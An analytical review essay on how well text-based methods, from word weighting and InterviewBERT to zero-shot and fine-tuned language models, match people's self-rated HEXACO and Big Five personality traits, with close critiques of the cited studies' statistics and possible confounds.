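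The data came from about 58,000 people applying for jobs such as retail assistant, call centre agent and engineer. They typed their answers into an online chat interview that the Melbourne company Sapia sells to employers. Answers averaged about 110 words. The examples Dai and colleagues give include questions about a problem the applicant solved in an unusual way, a missed deadline, and a time they helped their team.

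The applicants also rated themselves on a questionnaire based on HEXACO. All six traits together took close to 50 statements, or about eight per trait. To spare applicants, Sapia showed each of them the statements for only some of the traits, at least two and at most six. As a result, Honesty-Humility has the fewest self-ratings and Extraversion almost three times as many. In the 10% of the data they had kept for testing, Dai and colleagues found these correlations with self-ratings:

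| Trait | Word weighting and topics | GloVe embeddings | InterviewBERT, average of word vectors | InterviewBERT, summary vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Emotionality | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Agreeableness | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Openness to Experience | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
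| Mean | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The best Openness model explains 20% of the variance in self-ratings and the best Agreeableness model explains 8%. Put another way, if one picks two applicants at random, the Openness model will give the higher score to the one with the higher self-rating about 65% of the time. For Agreeableness the figure is 59%, and a coin would manage 50%. (Both figures assume that the scores follow a bell curve.)

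Despite its extra pretraining on interview answers, InterviewBERT raised the mean correlation only from 0.33 to 0.37, or from 11% of the variance to 14%. A similar 2020 study of interview answers, by two of the three authors, used only word weighting and topics, and its mean correlation was 0.39. Dai and colleagues mention this but defend the newer method on other grounds, such as its ability to show which words in an answer got the most attention.

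InterviewBERT also didn't narrow the gap between Openness and Agreeableness, which was 0.16 with word weighting and 0.17 with the better InterviewBERT figures. If Agreeableness were harder to predict only because simple methods miss context, a model that uses context should have narrowed the gap.

The gap is too large to be explained by which applicants happened to be in the test set. With about 1,600 test applicants for each trait, it is between 0.11 and 0.23, allowing for the margin of error. But the two figures come from partly different people. The applicants who rated their Openness wrote an average of 96 words per answer, and those who rated their Agreeableness wrote 81. The two groups may also have answered different questions, because Sapia chooses interview questions to suit the job.

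### Reasons to doubt the figures

All three authors worked for Sapia, which has a commercial interest in a good result. They have not made the data public, citing legal and privacy restrictions. However, a company trying to make its product look good could have left out the 2020 comparison.

If Dai and colleagues did not split their data by applicant, leakage could have made all six correlations too high. The 2020 study makes this less worrying. It joined each applicant's answers into one text, so a random split could not have divided them between training and test data, and its correlations were just as high. Leakage would also have to raise the correlation for Openness much more than for Agreeableness to produce the gap, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

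Applicants also had a reason to flatter themselves. Their average self-rating was 4.23 out of 5 for Honesty-Humility and 3.89 for Agreeableness, but only 3.30 for Openness, perhaps because fewer people think a shop wants unconventional staff. Flattery could lower the correlations by adding error to the self-ratings. It could also raise them, because applicants who flatter themselves on the questionnaire probably do the same in their written answers. These effects can't be separated with the available data.

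### Is 0.4 a ceiling?

Dai and colleagues point out that the correlations for three of their traits exceeded 0.4, which they describe as the usual upper limit "for predicting personality with behavior". That limit comes from research on how well trait scores predict behaviour and life outcomes, so it doesn't show that these results are close to the best possible. Divorce, for example, depends on much besides personality, so its correlation with a trait would stay modest even if psychologists could measure the trait perfectly. A text-based score and a self-rating are two measures of the same trait, so other influences don't limit their correlation in the same way. In Lee and Ashton's data, acquaintances' ratings correlated above 0.4 with self-ratings on all six traits.

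Human judges are a better benchmark, and a recent HEXACO dataset includes ratings from judges who saw only interview answers. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 646 Americans applied for a fictitious management traineeship by recording video answers to six questions. They also completed the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. Four of the questions each targeted one trait. The Agreeableness question asked people to think of situations when someone had annoyed them and to explain how they usually react and why. At least three trained raters watched each person's answers and rated the traits the questions targeted.

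| Trait | InterviewBERT, job applicants | Trained raters, mock applicants | Close acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Extraversion | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Agreeableness | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

All the figures are correlations with self-ratings. The columns come from different people and partly different questionnaires, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. The conditions were also unequal, because InterviewBERT read five to seven answers and had learned from thousands of self-ratings, while the trained raters watched a single answer of a minute or two for each trait. InterviewBERT did about as well as the raters on three traits and better on Honesty-Humility. Both agreed with self-ratings much less than someone who has known the person for years does.

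The acquaintances' ratings also matched self-ratings better on Openness (0.56) than on Agreeableness (0.47). This gap is about half the size of the one in Dai and colleagues' data, even though the acquaintances read no interview answers. InterviewBERT reached about 80% of the acquaintances' correlation for Openness, Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Honesty-Humility, and 60% for Agreeableness. It fell furthest short on Emotionality, where it reached only half of their correlation (0.30 against 0.61).

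### Newer HEXACO studies

Recent HEXACO research does little to confirm or refute the ranking, because much of it leaves out Openness. Zhang and colleagues wrote no question for Openness or Emotionality and tested programs only on the four traits in the table above. *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion* (2026) identifies the same four as the traits that matter in video interviews. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, cover all six traits, but language models wrote the life stories from real people's trait scores. Their results therefore concern how models portray personality and can't show how much people reveal in their own writing.

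In the master's thesis *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)* (University of Cape Town, 2025), Cronje scored all six HEXACO traits from transcripts of video interviews with 161 mock candidates. A program counted keywords from a fixed dictionary for each trait, and Cronje compared its scores with the judgements of 15 trained raters. The correlations were 0.21 for Honesty-Humility, 0.16 for Conscientiousness, 0.12 for Emotionality, 0.09 for Extraversion, and 0.05 for both Agreeableness and Openness.

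Cronje also reports an overall correlation of 0.29 and suggests that the program may be useful for general screening. That figure is misleading because it pools all six traits into one set of 966 pairs of scores, which mixes differences between traits with differences between people. The raters gave Conscientiousness the highest average and Emotionality the lowest, and the program's averages were in a broadly similar order. A program that gave every candidate the same six scores could therefore get a positive pooled correlation without distinguishing between candidates. The six traits' separate correlations average 0.11.

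The thesis's sample of 161 people is too small to show which of the two traits is easier to predict. A correlation of 0.05 in a sample that size could easily reflect a true value anywhere from −0.10 to 0.20. The thesis does show how much the result for Openness depends on the method. The keyword program gave nearly everyone the same Openness score, with a standard deviation of 0.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.50 for the raters. Dai and colleagues also counted words in their simplest model, but they learned the weights from applicants' self-ratings, and that model reached a correlation of 0.39.

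So the evidence that Openness is the easier HEXACO trait comes almost entirely from one company's interviews.

### Does the ranking hold for the Big Five?

The Big Five literature is much larger. The broadest comparison is *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* (Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 23 studies that compared computer analysis of people's writing with Big Five questionnaires. Eighteen of the studies used text from social networks. The average correlation was highest for Openness (0.30), followed by Extraversion and Conscientiousness (both 0.27), and lowest for Agreeableness and Neuroticism (both 0.26).

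This is the same order that Dai and colleagues found, but the gap between Openness and Agreeableness is only 0.04, and the correlations for Openness range from 0.02 to 0.78 across studies. Conference papers averaged 0.50 for Openness, twice the average for journal articles, which is a reason to doubt some of the best results. The journal articles averaged 0.25 for Openness and 0.23 for Agreeableness.

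Comparing the two traits within each study is more informative, because the people, texts and method are the same. Of the 22 studies that report both traits, 13 have a higher correlation for Openness, seven have a higher one for Agreeableness, and two are tied. That split could easily be chance, but all seven results favoring Agreeableness come from just three articles. The largest study also favors Openness. Schwartz and colleagues (2013) analyzed the Facebook posts of about 72,000 people and got 0.42 for Openness and 0.31 for Agreeableness. Park and colleagues' Facebook model has a similar gap, with 0.43 and 0.35. Openness therefore seems somewhat easier to predict from Facebook posts when a model has a lot of training data.

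The order is different again with zero-shot scoring. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 and four small open models classify each Big Five trait as present or absent in student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Openness and Agreeableness were both relatively easy to classify, and Extraversion and Neuroticism were the hardest.

"Relatively easy" means very little here, though. Di Cursi and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "yes" labels that are correct with the share of true "yes" texts that the model finds. They calculated F1 separately for "yes" and "no" and looked for experiments where both scores reached 0.5, which is about what random guessing gets when the two groups are equal in size. Only 13 of the 135 experiments met this threshold. Most of the 13 involved Agreeableness or Openness, and the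 best, for Agreeableness in Facebook updates, reached about 0.6 on both scores. Results this close to guessing are weak evidence about which traits are easier to predict, and the models are several generations old. Di Cursi and colleagues also say that the easiest traits vary with the dataset and the method.

Interviews don't consistently favour Openness either. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), no trait reached a correlation of 0.26 with any method, so Openness was well below the 0.45 reported by Dai and colleagues. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhu and others in which GPT-4 models rated 102 people from 15-minute interviews. Only Agreeableness had a moderate correlation (0.25).

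### Why might Agreeableness be harder in job interviews?

Dai and colleagues leave this question to future research, but a lack of training data isn't the reason, because the two traits had self-ratings from almost the same number of people (15,995 for Openness and 15,683 for Agreeableness).

A narrow spread of self-ratings doesn't explain the lower correlation for Agreeableness either. Correlations shrink when people barely differ on a trait, but the standard deviations were nearly the same for Agreeableness (0.48) and Openness (0.49). Conscientiousness had the narrowest spread of all six traits (0.43), and the model still reached a correlation of 0.41.

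The Agreeableness scale could be less reliable than the Openness scale, and Dai and colleagues give no reliability figures for either. But the difference would have to be enormous. By the formula for unreliability, equal underlying correlations would come out as 0.28 and 0.45 only if

$$\frac{\text{reliability}_A}{\text{reliability}_O} = \left(\frac{0.28}{0.45}\right)^2 \approx 0.39$$

If the Openness scale had a reliability of 0.80, the Agreeableness scale's reliability would have to be about 0.31 for unreliability alone to explain the gap in how well the two traits are predicted. A scale that unreliable would be close to useless, so unreliability may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

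The interview questions are a more promising explanation. Asking how someone solved a problem in an unusual way is almost a direct question about Creativity, one of the four facets of Openness. HEXACO Agreeableness is mostly about how people respond when others treat them badly, but none of the four example questions that Dai and colleagues print is about anger, grudges or forgiveness. An answer about covering a colleague's shift seldom shows how the person responds to bad treatment.

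This explanation seems incomplete, because even when Zhang and colleagues asked people about annoyance, raters' judgements correlated with self-rated Agreeableness at only 0.25. The raters largely agreed about how patient each person sounded, with a reliability of about 0.81 for their combined ratings, but people who sounded patient often didn't rate themselves that way. Correcting for unreliability in both the ratings and the questionnaire raises the correlation only to about 0.30.

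A small study in Moreno and colleagues' meta-analysis also suggests that Openness is easier to predict than Agreeableness. Kwantes and colleagues (2016) had 87 people write about five scenarios, each meant to bring out one Big Five trait. The correlation was 0.31 for Openness and 0.02 for Agreeableness, although with so few people the true value for Agreeableness could be as high as 0.23. The psychologist Björn Hommel described more encouraging early results in a 2022 interview with EJP Blog. Written answers to trait-related prompts, such as one about being badly wronged, correlated substantially with HEXACO scores. Hommel was speaking of the traits in general, so this doesn't show that Agreeableness did as well as the others.

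Applicants may also have a strong incentive to sound patient, whether or not they are. Dai and colleagues print a sample answer from a tutor who was "always happy" to take on extra children when a colleague was away. The tutor may well be patient, but an irritable tutor who wanted the job would write much the same thing. When nearly all applicants describe themselves as cheerful helpers, a model has little in the text to tell them apart, even if their questionnaire answers differ.

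This explanation doesn't fit Conscientiousness well. Employers want it at least as much as Agreeableness, and applicants rated themselves even higher on it, yet the model predicted it fairly well. One possible reason is that writing a job application takes conscientiousness, so a careful, complete answer is a small sample of conscientious behaviour. Being polite to a recruiter doesn't show how someone treats a rude colleague. Friends have often seen the person keep or lose their temper, which may be why they judge Agreeableness so much better.

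Openness, by contrast, may show in what people choose to write about. An applicant who likes new ideas can mention an invention or an odd solution in reply to almost any question. The results for simple word weighting fit this, since using words and topics alone reached 0.39 for Openness but only 0.23 for Agreeableness. The useful words are probably not the ones that name the trait, because Karl and Fischer found that such words hardly correlated with self-rated Openness. But Dai and colleagues did not publish a list of the words or topics that mattered, so the idea that Openness shows in people's choice of subject remains untested.

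A rich vocabulary can also be a misleading sign of Openness. In Zhang and colleagues' data, raters' judgements of Openness were related to a person's education level, while self-rated Openness was not. The raters may have mistaken education for curiosity. A program trained on self-ratings is less likely to make this mistake, because in such data education would not help it predict them.

The last explanation is that "Agreeableness" means different things in these studies. The gap between Openness and Agreeableness was 0.17 in Dai and colleagues' HEXACO data, but only 0.11 and 0.08 in the two large Facebook studies and 0.04 in the Big Five meta-analysis. We would expect this pattern if Big Five Agreeableness is easier to detect. It includes compassion, which people can express in a birthday message or a post about a sick friend, whereas the HEXACO version includes patience, which shows mainly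 under provocation. But the HEXACO figures come from job applications and the Big Five figures mostly from social media, so the difference could be due to the kind of text. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same people both questionnaires and training a model to predict each set of self-ratings from the same free-text answers.

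## How closely do current language models match people's self-ratings?

InterviewBERT was trained on thousands of scored applicants, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with self-ratings. Newer chat models can score a text without such training (zero-shot), but researchers disagree about how well they do it. Wright and colleagues report that zero-shot scores of everyday talk match self-ratings about as well as friends' ratings do. A team at Kent State University had similar models score long interviews and found almost no agreement with self-ratings. After fine-tuning a model on those interviews, the team reported a correlation above 0.7 for Conscientiousness.

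The InterviewBERT figure is an average over the HEXACO traits, but these newer studies used Big Five questionnaires, so "Agreeableness" in their results refers to the Big Five trait.

### Early results from Facebook posts

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 1,000 Facebook users from 1 to 5 on each trait, based on each user's latest 200 status updates. Peters and Matz ran every request three times and averaged the scores. The users had already filled in a 100-item questionnaire.

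Correlations with self-ratings averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 across both. GPT-4's correlations ranged only from 0.26 for Conscientiousness to 0.33 for Openness, with Agreeableness at 0.32. Both models date from March 2023.

Peters and Matz call this similar to what purpose-built models achieve. Park and colleagues' Facebook model did somewhat better, with 0.43 for Openness and 0.35 for Agreeableness, but it was trained on self-ratings from tens of thousands of people.

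For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.30 on average, almost the same as the correlation for GPT-4's scores. These ratings are a weak benchmark, because the questionnaire had only two items per trait, and acquaintances in Lee and Ashton's much larger HEXACO study reached correlations of 0.46 to 0.61.

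### Streams of thought and video diaries

Wright and colleagues used speech instead of posts. One group of participants recorded whatever came to mind, and another recorded a short video diary every day. Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA, used the transcripts to answer personality questions about each person.

Wigler and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.415 for the streams of thought, which corresponds to 17% of the variance in self-ratings. The samples were small. Just over 160 people took part, according to *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study. A later paper by Ringwald and colleagues on the diaries covers 108 people, so the stream-of-thought group probably had only 50 or 60. In a group of 55, a correlation of 0.415 for a single trait would have a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.61. An average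 over five traits varies less, but chance could still affect it considerably.

Nobody who knew the participants rated them, so the study compared the models with agreement figures from other published studies. The news release opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close friends and family do, and says only further down that the study did not compare the models with friends or family.

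How models compare with human raters therefore depends on which figures one picks. A correlation of 0.415 is higher than the 0.30 that Peters and Matz give for Facebook friends, and close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that Ringwald and colleagues quote for ratings of mental health problems by people who know the person. But it is lower than all six of Lee and Ashton's correlations for close acquaintances. It is fair to say that models match self-ratings about as well as a casual friend does, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they do better than family members.

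### How much does averaging models help?

Wright and colleagues got the closest agreement with self-ratings from the average of all seven models. How much averaging adds depends on how similar the models' scores are. If each of k models correlates with self-ratings at r, and any two models' scores correlate with each other at ρ, the average correlates with self-ratings at

$$r_{\text{average}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

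*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the zero-shot scores of three models and found agreement between 0.54 and 0.76, depending on the trait. With seven models, the formula gives an improvement of 12% to 28%, which would raise a typical single model's 0.35 to between 0.39 and 0.45.

The true gain from averaging may be smaller, because the agreement statistic that Zhu and colleagues used tends to understate how closely the models' rankings match. It also falls when one model gives higher scores than another. Either way, averaging can't turn a correlation near zero into a useful one.

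### The same method on interviews about stress

Zhu and colleagues drew on interviews with 555 American adults from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. The interviewees included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from an injury or trauma, first-year students and members of the public. They answered three to five questions, speaking for up to three minutes on each, and produced 2,955 words on average. Of the 555, 518 completed the BFI-10, which measures each Big Five trait with two statements.

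The four models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. The highest correlation between a model's scores and self-ratings for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 mini on Conscientiousness. For single questionnaire statements, the highest was 0.27, on "tends to be lazy". For "is outgoing, sociable", every model's scores correlated negatively with self-ratings. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help, and it made their scores agree much less with one another.

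Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on the same 50 interviews. Its trait scores hardly changed between runs, and it repeated the same errors for the same people.

In one transcript, a student described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and friends. The model scored their Extraversion at 4.5, but the student's self-rating was 2.0. The gap may reflect an unusually busy week.

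Zhu and colleagues also removed punctuation and common words before scoring the text. This step is routine for programs that count words, but it is a problem for a language model, which relies on the deleted words. The standard list of common words they used includes "no" and "not". In the flatmate story, "There's no point staying angry with someone you live with" would become "theres point staying angry someone live", which sounds as if the writer holds a grudge.

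But this can't be the whole explanation. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a second study of the same interviews, in which they gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts as conversations, with the interviewer's questions left in. The zero-shot correlations were no better, as the first column of figures shows.

| Trait | Zero-shot, GPT-5 mini | Embeddings and ridge regression | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, run 1 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, run 2 |
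|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

### Can the correlation of 0.718 be right?

The last two columns show the main result of the second study, in which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on about 414 interviews and tested it on the remaining 104 or so. Correlations with self-ratings reached 0.718 for Conscientiousness and 0.631 for Agreeableness, much higher than any Dai and colleagues found with thousands of applicants.

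With 104 people, the 95% interval around 0.718 runs from 0.61 to 0.80, and the one around 0.631 runs from 0.50 to 0.73. Luck in the choice of test interviews could therefore explain some of why these figures are so high, but not most of it. The two training runs used identical settings and gave nearly the same results for Conscientiousness and Agreeableness, but their results for Extraversion were 0.39 and 0.17. The abstract presents the second run as the best, although that run's average over the five traits is lower.

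The result is more surprising because the questionnaire was short, which makes self-ratings less reliable and should lower the correlations. The two Conscientiousness statements had an alpha of 0.69, so correcting for that alone would raise the correlation from 0.718 to 0.86. With the same kind of correction, Conscientiousness ratings by acquaintances of five years correlate with self-ratings at about 0.55. Ten or fifteen minutes of talk about fires, illness or college seems unlikely to reveal so much more than years of friendship.

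A model could also reach a high correlation without learning about individuals. The five groups answered different questions, so a firefighter's interview is easy to tell from a student's. If the groups differ in their average self-ratings, a model can learn to recognise the group and predict its average.

Suppose half the participants averaged 1.8 for Conscientiousness and the other half 3.7. Given the overall standard deviation of 1.30 in this sample, a model that only told the two halves apart would reach a correlation of 0.73. More generally, if a share η² of the variance in self-ratings lies between groups, and the model's correlation within groups is r<sub>w</sub>, then its best overall correlation R satisfies

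$$R^2 = \eta^2 + (1-\eta^2)\,r_w^2$$

If the model had a respectable correlation of 0.40 within each group, differences between the groups would have to account for 42% of the variance to raise the overall correlation to 0.718. The group averages would then typically lie about 0.85 points from the overall average on a five-point scale. Ordinary differences between firefighters and students are much smaller, which counts against this explanation.

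The self-ratings in this sample were unusually low and widely spread. The average was 2.74 for Conscientiousness and 2.63 for Agreeableness, with standard deviations of 1.30 and 1.13. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, which used a 44-item version of the questionnaire, gives human norms of 3.55 and 3.66, with standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.72. A two-item scale should have a somewhat wider spread than a longer one, but not this much wider. The standard deviation and alpha imply that responses to the two Conscientiousness statements had an average variance of about 2.2, while picking numbers from 1 to 5 completely at random would produce a variance of 2.0. Many participants must therefore have answered at one end of the scale or the other.

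Large differences between the groups would produce such a spread, and so would inconsistencies in how the five original studies recorded or scored the answers. Either would give a fine-tuned model an easy pattern to learn. Inconsistent scoring could also explain why zero-shot scores failed so badly, since a model that read every interview correctly would still disagree with self-ratings that were scored in the wrong direction in one of the groups. However, this doesn't prove that a mistake occurred.

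With a smaller model's embeddings, ridge regression reached 0.58 for Conscientiousness after training on only 82 interviews, but 0.48 after training on all 414. This fits the same suspicion, since learning how conscientious people talk should take many more examples than the few needed to learn the averages of five easily recognised groups. The untuned ridge penalty could also explain the decline.

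The main article does not rule out the possibility that the model is recognizing which group a person belongs to. It reports results only for the pooled sample, with no correlations within a single group and no test on a group left out of training. Zhu and colleagues mention the pooling only as a reason why the findings may not carry over to other populations. Calculating the correlation separately for firefighters, students and the other groups would be a simple check. Until someone does this, the correlation of 0.718 is weak evidence that a model can infer Conscientiousness from an interview.

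The same caution applies to the poor result for Openness. Its two statements concern artistic interests and imagination, and their alpha was 0.43, so even a perfect measure of the underlying trait could not have correlated with them much above 0.65. Self-ratings also varied less for Openness than for the other four traits. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a much smaller model, however, reached a correlation of about 0.25. These results are weak evidence against Dai and colleagues' finding that Openness is the easiest HEXACO trait to predict.

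The 0.631 for Agreeableness also does not overturn their finding that Agreeableness is the hardest trait to predict. That figure is based on two statements, "is generally trusting" and "tends to find fault with others". The second is close to the HEXACO facet of Gentleness, but neither mentions anger.

### Why zero-shot scoring worked on diaries and not on interviews

The amount of text doesn't explain the difference. Participants in the diary study recorded about 15 diary entries of 120 words each, or about 1,800 words. The interviews were more than 1.5 times as long, and Peters and Matz's Facebook users supplied up to about 3,400 words.

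How the text was spread over time probably matters more. An interview happens on one day and covers a few events that the researchers chose, whereas fifteen diaries cover fifteen days, and each describes the event that mattered most to the person that day. A busy week or a bad mood therefore has less influence on the combined text, just as a 16-item questionnaire is more reliable than a single item. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models' ratings reflected passing states rather than lasting traits.

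The timing of the self-ratings matters too. Ringwald and colleagues had six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, score the diaries for five kinds of mental health problem, such as negative emotion and antagonism, and averaged the models' scores. These scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with questionnaires that participants filled in at the end of the same days, but only 0.28 with a questionnaire from the start of the study. Some of the agreement with daily ratings must therefore come from the diaries and ratings covering the same fortnight. The figure of 0.42 is also slightly inflated because the statistical model behind it removes some of the day-to-day noise before calculating the correlation.

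The diary participants may also have been easier to tell apart because the researchers recruited an even mix of people with and without a history of mental health treatment. That widens the range of Neuroticism scores in particular, and a wider range raises correlations.

Using a two-item questionnaire lowered the interview correlations only slightly. Correcting for this raises GPT-5 mini's correlation for Conscientiousness from 0.16 to 0.19. Differences between the prompts don't seem to matter much either. Wright and colleagues had models answer personality questions as the participant would, and Zhu and colleagues similarly asked models to score each BFI-10 statement, which produced the 0.27 correlation.

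Most of these explanations would make the interview correlations lower than the diary ones, but not obviously zero, or negative for Extraversion, given that GPT-4 achieved a correlation of 0.32 for that trait from Facebook posts. This is another reason to check the interview data before concluding that zero-shot scoring fails on interviews.

### Does fine-tuning do better than zero-shot scoring?

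Fine-tuned models usually perform better than zero-shot models when both are tested on the same texts. In a large sample of open-ended answers, Chawota and colleagues found that zero-shot scores performed worst and fine-tuned scores best, though both showed some validity. This is good evidence because the answers came from an assessment designed for the purpose.

Maharjan and colleagues trained a network on embeddings of Reddit posts and compared it with zero-shot scores from GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean squared error was 527 for the trained network and 766 for GPT-4o, so the trained network's error was 31% lower. They report it as 45% lower, but 45% is how much higher GPT-4o's error was.

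Mean squared error also increases when a model's predictions are too high or too low overall. The trained network was fitted to the self-ratings, which averaged about 44 for Agreeableness. GPT-4o did not have this average, so it could have ranked the users fairly well and still had a large error. Maharjan and colleagues do not report correlations for the two methods, which would have helped distinguish poor ranking from a wrong overall level.

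Their other results strengthen the suspicion that the same users appear in both the training and test data. In a separate test, the network had to distinguish posts by people above the median on a trait from posts by people below it. Given one post of each kind, each about 90 words long, it picked the one by the higher-scoring person about 82% of the time. Dai and colleagues' correlation of 0.45 for Openness, based on five to seven answers, corresponds to about 71% on this measure if scores follow a bell curve. The network did much better with a fraction of the text, which suggests that it recognised the writers.

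It is fairer to compare the better fine-tuned models with the better zero-shot results, even though the people and texts differ. Besides InterviewBERT's correlation of 0.37, Wigler and colleagues cite about 0.40 for a model that Oltmanns and others fine-tuned on the spoken life stories of 1,409 people, and 0.53 for one that Speer and others tested on open-ended answers from 904 people. Zero-shot correlations outside the Kent State interviews range from about 0.3 to 0.4. Fine-tuning probably raises the correlation, perhaps by 0.1 when the questions suit the traits. Self-ratings from several hundred people are therefore worth using for fine-tuning, but a researcher without them can still expect a modest correlation from a good zero-shot procedure.

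### Agents built from long interviews

A different approach gives a language model a long interview with someone and has it answer new questions as that person. The best-known example is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and others. Park's team interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent from each interview, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), by Matšenas, Lello and colleagues. An agent can fill in a personality questionnaire, which a researcher then scores in the usual way.

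The agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This figure is not comparable with a correlation of 0.85 for a trait. If nine people in ten agree with a statement, a program that always answers "agree" will match nine answers in ten without using any information about the individuals. Predicting trait scores requires capturing how people differ from one another, which is harder.

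Matšenas and colleagues tried a shorter, interactive version. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 brief chats with each participant, four for each Big Five trait, and could ask follow-up questions. A second model scored each participant's 20 transcripts together. The correlations with a 50-item questionnaire were 0.58 for Extraversion, 0.46 for Openness, 0.44 for Neuroticism, 0.42 for Conscientiousness and 0.38 for Agreeableness.

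These are good figures for a zero-shot method, but only 33 people finished the study. The 95% interval for Agreeableness runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the order of the traits is very uncertain. Everyone also did the chats before the questionnaire, and an hour spent describing their habits could easily have affected how they rated themselves.

Matšenas and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods' average scores for three traits. This isn't enough to support their conclusion that the methods gave equivalent scores for those traits, because a sample of 33 can easily miss a real difference, and averages can be equal even when there are large errors in individual scores.

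Some evidence suggests that chatbots predict personality better from conversations meant to assess it. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an experiment by Peters and others in which a chatbot's scores correlated with self-ratings at about 0.44 when it was set up to assess the user. The correlation was lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People who want help with a task have little reason to talk about their relationships.

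### Models released in 2026

Wright, Zhu, Ringwald, Matšenas and their colleagues all used models from 2025 or earlier, including several small, cheap versions, so their results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. They also do not show steady improvement from one model to the next. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on all five traits in Facebook posts, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the Kent State interviews, the newer GPT-5 mini did no better than GPT-4.1 mini.

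Wigler and colleagues tested models from 2026 on HEXACO. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored the study's machine-written life stories, one for each of 290 real people. When GPT-4.1 wrote the stories and Sonnet 4.6 scored them, the scores correlated with the people's original self-ratings at 0.75 on average, ranging from 0.68 for Conscientiousness to 0.83 for Extraversion. Average correlations for nine combinations of writer and scorer were all between 0.72 and 0.75.

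A model that writes an agreeable character may rely on the same stereotypes as the model that scores it. Even so, the result suggests that when a text contains clear evidence about all six traits, current models can turn it into scores that closely match a questionnaire, and the choice of scoring model matters little. When models score people's own words, the correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 with self-ratings are therefore more likely to reflect what people leave out of their answers, and how they see themselves, than errors in interpreting the text. If so, better questions will improve predictions more than a stronger model will.

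## Which questions, and how much text, give a better score?

Questions written to bring out a particular trait usually give better scores than general ones. Chawota and colleagues compared the two kinds in a large set of written answers and found that text-based scores from trait-specific questions agreed more closely with self-ratings. They attribute the difference to these questions producing more narrative units (separate statements that bear on the trait). Answers with more of these units gave scores closer to the writers' self-ratings.

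The flatmate story has about three units for Agreeableness: the anger lasted an hour, the two people sat down together, and the writer sees no point in staying angry. The café answer is slightly longer, so a word count would rank it higher, but it has only "happy to help", which is weak evidence because nobody in the story behaved badly.

The link between narrative units and agreement is only a correlation, though. People who write many relevant statements may also know themselves better, which would bring their self-ratings closer to any accurate score.

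An experiment with random assignment gives stronger evidence that the questions matter. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot, which then scored their Big Five traits from the conversation. The average correlation with self-ratings was 0.44 when the chatbot had instructions to find out about these traits without the user noticing, 0.22 when it only had to get to know the user, and 0.12 when it was a plain assistant. Telling people to chat naturally, rather than to use the chatbot however they liked, made no significant difference.

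Telling the chatbot which traits to ask about therefore doubled the correlation, with the same number of messages and the same scoring model. People found the trait-focused conversations as natural and pleasant as the friendly ones. However, as in Matšenas and colleagues' study, everyone filled in the questionnaire after the chat. If the chat influenced how people rated themselves, that would raise the correlation most in the group that had talked about traits.

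### Can questions about careers do just as well?

*The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026), an Auburn University dissertation, tested existing prediction models and general language models on chatbot conversations in which 133 people had answered questions about their vocational interests. The models scored each person's personality, intellect and emotional intelligence. For personality and intellect, the scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as scores from questions written for those traits, and sometimes better. The prediction models couldn't score emotional intelligence well from these conversations, but the general language models did better.

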